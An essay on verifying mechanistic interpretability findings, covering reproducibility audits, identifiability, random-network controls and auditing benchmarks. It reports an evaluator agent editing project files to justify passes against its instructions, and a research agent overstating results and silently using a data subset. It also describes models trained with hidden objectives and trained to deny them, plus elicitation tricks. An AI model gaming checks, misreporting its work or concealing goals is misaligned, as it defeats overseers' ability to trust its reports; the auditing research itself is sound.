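More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure. Three experts went through the same checklist as MechEvalAgent and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the answers. Two restricted versions, one that was given only the report and one that could read the code but not run it, agreed with them only about 45% of the time, slightly less than random guessing would. Both versions tended to mark too many items as failures.

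The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, from one hour for the replications to 3.35 hours for the human-written projects. MechEvalAgent typically took less than 30 minutes for a project by the research agent and about an hour for a human-written one.

The agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because a program that marked every item as passed would agree with the experts about 85% of the time. This assumes that each of the 87 failures the experts recorded is a separate answer, out of roughly 600 (30 projects with about 20 checklist items each).

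The counts of failures are more informative. The experts found 87 and MechEvalAgent found 118, including 67 that both found, for a total of 138. If all of these are real, the experts missed 37% and MechEvalAgent missed 14%. There are probably other failures that neither found. If each finds failures independently, the estimated total is 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153, which leaves 15 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, since both are likely to notice the obvious failures.

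These estimates rest on limited human evidence. The three experts co-wrote the study, and each project was examined by only one of them, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. They also rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system.

The pass rule was also strict. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, a sound item would fail overall 14% of the time. With ten reproducibility items, 79% of perfect projects would then have at least one failure. The real effect is smaller because the three runs mostly agreed. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

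The team was strict because Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback. In early tests it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes.

### Software faults and doubtful conclusions

Many of the reproducibility failures are weak evidence about whether a finding is true. Code often stopped because a package was missing or because two lists of numbers had different lengths. One published notebook wouldn't open because its file lacked closing braces. Repeated blocks of code also count as a failure on the checklist, though the experts and MechEvalAgent agreed on that item in only 30% to 40% of projects. A competent programmer can fix most of these faults, and the research agent often fixed its own errors in the next step.

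The item on statistical uncertainty alone accounts for the whole coherence figure. All 20 projects by the research agent and four of the ten human-written ones failed it (24 of 30, or 80%), for example because they reported no error bars. Missing error bars are a real weakness, especially when circuits vary this much between samples, but they don't make a conclusion false.

Other failures do affect the conclusion:

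- In its replication of the Mary and John task, the research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Its own test showed that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name.
- For a project on questions that a text doesn't answer, the agent claimed to have found an important circuit. Removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.
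- A human-written project reported that its method for erasing knowledge from a model withstands attacks, but the published code left out the attacks, so nobody can reproduce that part.

In a project on acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the model, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert had not noticed. The conclusion holds because the full dataset gives a better result, but the same shortcut could easily have hidden a bad one.

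Seven of the 30 projects (about 23%, far below 90%) failed the item on whether the researchers had justified their choices and conclusions. This is probably the study's closest measure of how many conclusions were doubtful, although the item also covers unexplained design choices.

Human experts still caught things the system missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the research agent reported a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average over the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone. Rerunning the experiment would produce the same 0.13, so someone has to notice that the agent described it wrongly.

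### Findings about models that outsiders can't open

A checker can rerun these experiments only if they have the model. Some of the best-known findings concern Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are secret. Outsiders can prompt a Claude model and read its answers while Anthropic still offers it, but they can't read or change its activations.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how a Claude model arrives at its answers. It reports that the model's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it gets the result, a finding that Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues mention in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Anyone can ask Claude to add two numbers and explain how it did so, but only Anthropic can compare the explanation with the internal calculation.

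Outsiders can repeat the method on other models. The paper uses attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model took to reach an output. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* announced a free library for making these graphs on open models, and *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) describes Neuronpedia, a website where people can make them for Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model. Five organisations then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, but one of them was Anthropic, so this was not a fully independent check.

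Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to how GPT-2 completes a year, a task for which researchers had described a circuit in 2023. The company concluded that the method can find interesting structure with little human guidance. It also saw hints that the second network, which the method trains to imitate the model, may break a mechanism down differently. This is useful evidence about the method, but it can't confirm how Claude adds.

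The most detailed outside test so far concerns a later paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a small set of concepts available for reasoning and for reporting in words, while most of its processing goes on elsewhere. To find these concepts, they introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

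J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a tiny change at layer ℓ would affect the final layer. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later.

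Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, received a draft and tried to replicate the main findings with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In his commentary, he reports that the core claims held up, though the individual results were mixed:

- Exchanging one concept for another had a weak effect in the expected direction on what the model reported.
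- Tests with misspelled words and with several languages worked.
- In questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy.
- The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks the likely reasons are mistakes by his team or the weaker model.

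Nanda's results were least clear on two-fact questions, poetry and arithmetic, where he had found the original experiments among the most convincing in the paper. Qwen may work differently, his team may have made mistakes, or the original results may be less general than they seem. His team could check its code for mistakes by running it on the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it would need the model's weights. Without them, a failed replication is about as hard to interpret as one in cancer biology.

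Other people have used the lens on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the lens to language, vision and video models. This work makes it more likely that the lens detects something real in networks generally, but it doesn't test the claims about Claude.

Outsiders can also propose tests for the company to run. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft did not show concepts entering the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory of the human brain requires. Gurnee and colleagues then added an analysis in which ambiguous evidence quickly settles into one interpretation in later layers. Nanda suggested that the model might get from France to Paris by simply adding activations, and the team ran further experiments that counted against this. Such exchanges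 can rule out rival explanations that the authors had not considered, but readers still have to trust the company's measurements.

### Keeping a public record of reruns

Nanda's replication appeared in a commentary that Anthropic had invited, but most reruns have no such outlet. Lan and colleagues complain that useful replications and failed attempts end up in chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where few people find them. They propose a platform that would collect these results next to the original paper. It would also track which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which later claims are in doubt when an early result fails.

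They expect the discussions to produce guidelines over time. For patching, a guideline might require researchers to use several sets of prompts and report how much the results vary. Another might require running the method on a random network, where it should find nothing. As a precedent, they cite a 2001 biology standard for what researchers must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. They want the guidelines to set minimum requirements, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

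This is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that enough researchers would take part. Quick reruns should help, since a volunteer can contribute something useful in an afternoon. Some tools already exist, including a community program for replicating interpretability papers, which Neuronpedia (2026) lists as a test version. Such a platform would still depend on companies to check findings about closed models.

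### The cost compared with biology

The slowest group of projects in the MechEvalAgent study took an expert 3.35 hours per project. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $335, less than 1% of the $40,000 per completed experiment in the cancer project. Computing adds little to the cost for small models. Even for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, Nanda's team calculated a rough Jacobian lens from four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 processors. That would cost about $80 at $10 per processor-hour. Nanda also found that a coding agent could do most of the replication from the paper, though he recommends checking its work.

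The comparison is somewhat biased in interpretability's favor, because the experts could start from existing code, while the cancer researchers had to carry out every experiment from scratch. Nanda's replication is a closer match, but he doesn't say how many hours it took. His team also had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer, and wasn't sure the questions were hard enough. Rerunning the model takes little effort, and much of the remaining work is deciding what would count as the same experiment.

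Reproduction checks whether the code, data and model give the published numbers. It catches invented results and undisclosed shortcuts, but a bug in the original code will give the same wrong number each time. Replication with new code can expose the bug, and replication with new prompts can show that the result was an accident of the sample. Neither reproduction nor replication settles how to interpret the numbers, so rerunning the attention measurement for head 2.6 would not end the dispute over its label.

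## How reproducible experiments can support a wrong explanation

An experiment on a network can give the same results every time and still support a wrong account of how the network works, because a different account may predict the same results. For example, Wu and colleagues found that the interventions used to support the elimination account of S5 gave similar results in networks that can't work by elimination. Repeating such an experiment, or running it on more inputs, doesn't help, because its value as evidence depends on which rival explanations it could have ruled out.

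### Two circuits for one function

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits it and no other. In statistics, a model's parameters are identifiable if different values always lead to different distributions of data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to interpretability by asking whether the field's usual tests can rule out all but one explanation of a fixed behaviour.

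The function XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows how this can fail. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (AND). Another is to look for "a without b" and for "b without a", and accept either. Here is a made-up network that does both at once, with four neurons:

p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), r = ReLU(a − b), s = ReLU(b − a).

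ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network computes the score p − 2q + r + s and outputs 1 if the score is above 0.5.

| a, b | p | q | r | s | Full score | Score from p and q only | Score from r and s only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

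If a researcher keeps neurons p and q and sets the others to zero, the network still gets every answer right, and the researcher concludes that it combines OR with AND. A colleague who keeps r and s instead gets the same result, but concludes that the network detects one input without the other. Anyone can repeat either experiment, and neither has sampling error because both cover all four input combinations, but each researcher has missed half of the network.

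Two further experiments would help the researchers. Removing p alone changes no answer, which the first researcher would not expect. Removing q alone makes the network answer 1 when both inputs are 1, which the second would not expect. Only an account that includes both circuits predicts both results. Identifiability therefore depends on both the network and which experiments count as evidence.

### Every explanation of a very small network

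Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in networks that had learned XOR. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to try every possible circuit. They searched in two directions, matching the two ways researchers usually work.

In the first search, the team started by looking for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, like p above, looks like OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and like AND if it is between 1 and 2. They accepted a reading of a circuit if every gate fitted its neuron's activations and followed from the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings each, or 45,543 in total.

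In the second search, the team started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where the algorithm's intermediate steps might be. A placement was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. The team tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each.

These totals probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the result. In the four-neuron network above, six of the 16 possible sets of neurons compute XOR, but only two of those six have no unnecessary neurons. Still, Méloux and colleagues judged most of the explanations incompatible with one another, and choosing the simplest still left more than one.

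The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. These medians exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

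The team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. It isn't clear how far this result applies to large models, which have more neurons but also perform far more tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is somewhat reassuring, although the search covered only neurons that the researchers had already selected.

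Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so there will always be more than one. An account in terms of gates and one in terms of weights can both be right. The problem arises when two accounts at the same level predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run.

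### Fitting any algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test than matching outputs. Researchers write down an algorithm with intermediate variables and check whether parts of the network behave like those variables. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might have one variable that records which of the two people, the first-named or the second-named, is the giver. The test goes like this:

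1. Choose two sentences with different givers.
2. Run the algorithm on the first sentence, but give the variable its value from the second, and note the answer.
3. Run the network on the first sentence, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the variable with those from the second.
4. Compare the two answers. The share of sentence pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

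A variable seldom has its own neuron, so researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates with a reversible function called the alignment map. They train the map to maximize the accuracy. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be anything. They proved that for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map gives a perfect match, provided that five conditions hold:

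- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's answer and output activations that lead to that answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

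An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Sutter and colleagues tested that case on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. When the map was an eight-layer network, the algorithm for the Mary and John task matched the largest model almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The two smallest models never learned it, and the algorithm matched them too. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training.

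In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored certain variables. Non-linear maps, which are more flexible, had no such drop in accuracy, so the apparent discovery disappeared.

The experiments were more favourable to causal abstraction than the theorem in one respect. A map trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names, so it had probably memorised something about the names. Holding back part of the vocabulary for testing is easy and would have revealed that these maps fail on new names.

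Researchers who use only linear maps avoid the theorem, and they have some grounds for doing so. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do have them. But the experiment then assumes linearity, so a good result can't confirm it. Linear maps can also produce misleading results. In *Parasite Features* (2026), a linear map more flexible than a rotation created a pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

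### Results from untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers so many places that some will pass a statistical test by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model. They replaced all its weights with random numbers, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance on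 sentences it had not been trained on.

The comparison with the salmon is loose, because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, while a random network's activations do depend on the words in the review. If "awful" changes the activations in a recognisable way, a probe can learn to detect that change. The probe's success may be real, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

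Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored the features automatically. To score a feature, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active and describes the feature. A language model then gets the description and new passages with certain tokens marked, and decides which passages have the right tokens marked.

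In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, though training made more of a difference in the smaller models. The method can still give bad scores. When the team gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation, the scores fell almost to chance.

Heap and colleagues suspect that the structure comes partly from language itself, in which most words and topics are rare, and that random layers preserve it. The trained and randomised models did differ on another measure. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomised models stayed tied to one token or a few. So the high scores probably reflected accurate descriptions of very simple features. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is no evidence that autoencoders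 learn more from trained models than from randomised ones. They do not rule out that autoencoders learn more from trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder but left the language models unchanged. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at finding features that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's knowledge.

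In one of the restricted versions, feature directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to a random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. These features could therefore have learned a good deal. The result is still a problem for the benchmarks, because they barely distinguished restricted features from unrestricted ones.

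### When removing a part changes little

The neuron p in the XOR example is active on three of the four inputs, but removing it changes none of the answers because r and s are enough to produce them. Something similar happens in language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues, who removed components that had appeared causally important and found that the model's behaviour did not change, because other pathways led to the same result. They called this the hydra effect.

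Méloux and colleagues respond by distinguishing the effect of removing a component from the claim that the mechanism is located there. Researchers often conflate the two. The effect is a definite number that anyone can reproduce with the same model and inputs, but it doesn't establish where the mechanism is, because the network may contain redundant components. In the XOR network, removing q alone causes an error, which makes q look indispensable, but removing p and q together causes none.

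Testing groups of components is more informative than testing them one at a time, but the number of groups doubles with every added component. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and the 144 heads of Pythia-160M have about 2 × 10⁴³. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in causal abstraction at a coarser level, where several redundant parts can count as one variable. Researchers then don't have to choose between p and r, but the explanation gives less detail about how the network does the computation.

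### When patching opens an unused path

Patching can also create an effect that plays no part in the network's normal operation. Suppose a model that completes the sentence about Mary and John has two activations, u and d. Activation u is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but later layers ignore it. Activation d is 0 in every ordinary run, but raising it to 1 would, through later layers, make the model answer "Mary". The model normally computes the name from other activations.

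A researcher now patches along the diagonal between u and d. The "John" run has the values (−1, 0) and the "Mary" run has (1, 0). Replacing the John run's component along the diagonal with the Mary run's changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Since d is now 1, the model answers "Mary", and the researcher concludes that the model stores the name along the diagonal. The experiment gives this result every time. But patching u alone does nothing, because no later part of the model reads it, and patching d alone does nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

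Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who use trained alignment maps to find such directions, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that the explanations from their method are useful because they still allow people to predict and manipulate the model.

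In the invented example, this reply is correct for someone who wants to change the answer, because they can do so using the diagonal. But deleting the diagonal wouldn't stop the model from using the name, because the real route would remain intact.

### What controls and statistics can fix

The simplest remedy is to repeat the analysis on randomised copies of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. If m of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

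p-value = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

The team used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. A finding was therefore significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network beat all 20. For sentiment, this time with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed the new test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. When the team probed Pythia-160M for the location of places in the world, its final layers also passed.

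With so few random networks, the test can easily miss real differences. It also checks many layers at once, and the salmon study showed why that is risky. A standard correction for BERT's 12 layers would divide the 5% threshold by 12, and a result could meet that stricter threshold only with at least 239 random networks.

A random control rules out findings that come from the data or the architecture rather than training, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both depend on training. A trained network that is known to work differently, like the networks that add modulo 53, is sometimes a better control, but researchers need to understand that network first.

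A similar test for circuits compares the proposed circuit with random sets of components. Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. Even a crude comparison would have kept the research agent in the study by Bai and colleagues from calling a circuit important when removing random components did more damage than removing the circuit. In the XOR network, however, both the pair p and q and the pair r and s pass such a comparison, because no other pair of neurons computes the function.

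A circuit can also depend on the sample of prompts, and uncertainty estimates address that weakness. More data will usually reduce the variation, but it won't rule out rival explanations that fit equally well. A search method that always finds p and q, and never r and s, would look perfectly stable. Varying the method as well as the data reveals more. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven analytic choices and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so they are not just different descriptions of one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues would like researchers to report a set of explanations that fit, which is more honest than reporting one, although the set will still omit any rival that no method finds.

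The remaining remedy is to name a rival explanation and look for an experiment where the two imply different results. For example, another small XOR network has the neurons g = ReLU(a + b) and h = ReLU(a + b − 0.5) and the score 3g − 4h.

| Inputs | g | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Both neurons, g and h, are above 0 exactly when at least one input is 1, so either could represent OR. Both are above 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so either could also represent AND. Perhaps g is OR and h is AND, or the reverse, and no ordinary run can distinguish between these two explanations.

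One patch can distinguish the two readings of g. In this test, the network runs with both inputs at 1, but g is replaced with its value from the run with both inputs at 0. If g is OR, the patch turns OR off and the output should be 0. If g is AND, the patch turns AND off but leaves OR on, so the output should be 1. The score is 3 × 0 − 4 × 1.5 = −6, so the network outputs 0, and the reading of g as AND is wrong.

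Testing an explanation against a rival takes a single run, and nearly all the effort goes into thinking of the rival. Such a test can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody has proposed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests asking an easier question, whether different methods find equivalent features. If they don't, at least one method's result needs explaining, but even methods that agree may share an assumption, such as linearity, rather than have found something real.

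### The same problem in biology

Biologists face the same difficulty with worse instruments, which can usually record only a small part of a living system. Deleting a gene may change little because a related gene does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two further problems in neuroscience. Different groups got different results from the same brain scans and research question, and some researchers inferred a particular mental process from activity in a brain region involved in many.

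Biologists have evidence from outside the experiment. A gene that has hardly changed over hundreds of millions of years probably does something important. Anatomy limits which explanations are possible, because two brain areas with no fibres between them can't communicate directly. Medicine provides another test, since a drug that blocks the supposed cause of a disease should help patients.

Interpretability researchers have only partial substitutes for the evidence that evolution, anatomy and medicine give biologists. Training shapes a network somewhat as evolution shapes an animal, and researchers can rerun it, but it rewards good outputs regardless of how the network produces them. A network's wiring rules out fewer explanations than an animal's anatomy does, because in a standard layer every neuron connects to every neuron in the next. Using an explanation in a practical task can provide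 some of the testing that medicine provides for biology.

Biologists often disagree because they are missing data, and better instruments may eventually settle the matter. Interpretability researchers already have every number in the network, so better instruments won't settle their disagreements about which short summary of those numbers is right.

### One true mechanism or a useful account

How serious this problem is depends on what an explanation is for. On the realist view, a network has one true mechanism and the aim is to find it. On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues favour, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network, so two different explanations can both be good. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

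For a realist, verifying an explanation means ruling out its rivals. Rerunning the experiment that suggested the explanation can't do that, and nobody can be sure of having thought of every rival. But realists can test explanations of networks more thoroughly than explanations of organisms, because anyone can compute what any intervention on a network would do. An explanation that predicts the wrong result for an intervention is mistaken, no matter how many outputs it reproduces. In the four-neuron XOR network, testing interventions rules out both one-circuit explanations and leaves the two-circuit one.

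A pragmatist decides what an explanation is for before verifying it. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once these are set, there is an objective answer to which explanation is best, and researchers can check an explanation by testing it on new questions of the same kind. Either circuit is enough for someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers, but someone who plans to delete neurons needs to know about both.

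I think the pragmatic standard is more workable for most findings because ordinary experiments can meet it. Its weakness is that explanations get reused. Someone may later cite a direction that passed every test as a way to steer a model as evidence of what information the model represents. The earlier tests didn't cover that claim, so whoever makes it has to test it separately.

In the dispute over head 2.6, a pragmatist would ask whether the label is meant to predict the head's effect on the Mary and John task or its behaviour in ordinary text, and would test it only for the intended use. A realist would want one description that is accurate for both.

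## Checking against planted answers, prediction scores and practical tasks

Researchers can still test a finding quickly when, as with head 2.6, nobody can look up the right description. They can build a network whose workings they already know and see whether a method can be used to find them. They can test how well a written description predicts a feature's activations, or put a finding to practical use and compare the results with those of a simpler method. All of these tests give a score without a proof, but a good score doesn't always mean the explanation is right.

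### Networks with a known mechanism

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Since researchers wrote the program, they know what each head does and can count a method's mistakes. Suppose the program uses 5 of the transformer's 24 heads, and a circuit-finding method returns 6 heads, 4 of them correct. The method has missed a fifth of the circuit, and a third of the heads it returned aren't part of the circuit. Few other checks in interpretability give both error rates.

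Compiled weights are very different from trained ones, so a method might do well on compiled networks and badly on ordinary ones. *InterpBench* (2024) reduces this problem with 85 trained transformers based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified circuit for the Mary and John task. During training, the researchers swap activations between inputs in both the compiled network and the new one, and penalise the new network when the results differ. They also penalise it when parts outside the intended circuit affect the output.

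This still leaves researchers with a dilemma. They can't be sure which algorithm a network learned if they trained it only to do a task. They can force it to use an algorithm they chose, but ordinary training might never have produced such a network.

### Planted decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) plant a rule in a network but don't specify how the network carries it out. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a certain car. Each copy follows its own decision tree, which uses one to four of the ten attributes listed in the question. An AI agent sees a copy's answers to ten questions and must predict its answers to 90 more. In some runs, the agent also gets the output of one interpretability tool for the first ten questions.

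The team also varied how the models explain their answers. When asked for their reasons, a third of the models give the true rule, a third give a false rule based on other attributes, and a third were not trained to explain their answers. This matters because a tool that seems to uncover a rule has added little if the model would have stated the rule anyway.

| What the agent gets besides the ten answers | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
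|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| No agent, only a vote among decision trees that fit the answers | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

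Asking the model for an explanation is the best method when that explanation is true. Otherwise RelP is best, with a gain of about four or five points over using the ten answers alone. Gradient methods estimate how much a small change to each attribute would affect the answer, which helps identify the attributes that the rule uses.

To find out why most other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues tested what determines the importance score that a tool gives to an attribute, using 80 of the car models. Whether the rule uses the attribute explained over half of the variation in RelP's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in scores from sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. (The logit lens applies a model's last step to activations from an earlier layer, to see which words they favour.) These tools can detect that a network represents a car's colour, but not whether colour affects the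 decision.

The voting program in the last row of the table uses no information from inside the network, yet it comes within about three points of RelP in every column. It does have the advantage of assuming that the rule is a decision tree. A planted rule at least makes it easy to test improvements. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent try 78 variants in about 25 hours, for about $600, and the best one beat RelP by only one or two points.

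### Models with a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders. The exercise is hard to repeat, because people who know the objective can't take part again.

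Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They made four versions of each:

- To plant the behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it.
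- To make the model deny the behaviour, they used either a milder or a more effective kind of training against confessions.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one other tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. This tool has another AI model write the beginnings of many texts, which the model under investigation then continues.

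Interpretability tools helped only with some of the models. For models trained on documents and the milder kind of denial, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations with the same kind of denial. With the more effective denial training, they lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

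A tool can hurt the agent's performance by giving it false leads. One tool changes a model's activations to make its answers more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. Tools that help should also be compared with other tools. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 with chat alone, but activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to 14 successes, and two of the prompting tools led to 15.

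Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking of methods in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Their models keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped a smaller model guess the secret, but simply beginning the secret-keeping model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue worked better.

AuditBench measures how often an investigation finds a behaviour that is there. It doesn't measure how often a reported behaviour is absent (the false-acceptance rate), because every model has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised. An agent that succeeds with one guess out of ten may have reported nine behaviours the model doesn't have. The false-acceptance rate matters at least as much to someone auditing a real model, and measuring it would require including models with nothing planted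 and letting the agent report that it found nothing.

### How planting affects the result

Researchers call these specially trained models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use. How researchers plant a behaviour can change how easy it is to find.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared each of 33 such models with its version from before the behaviour was added. They ran both versions on ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words for a model trained to like cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the text was unrelated to cats. An agent with this information did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose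 of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

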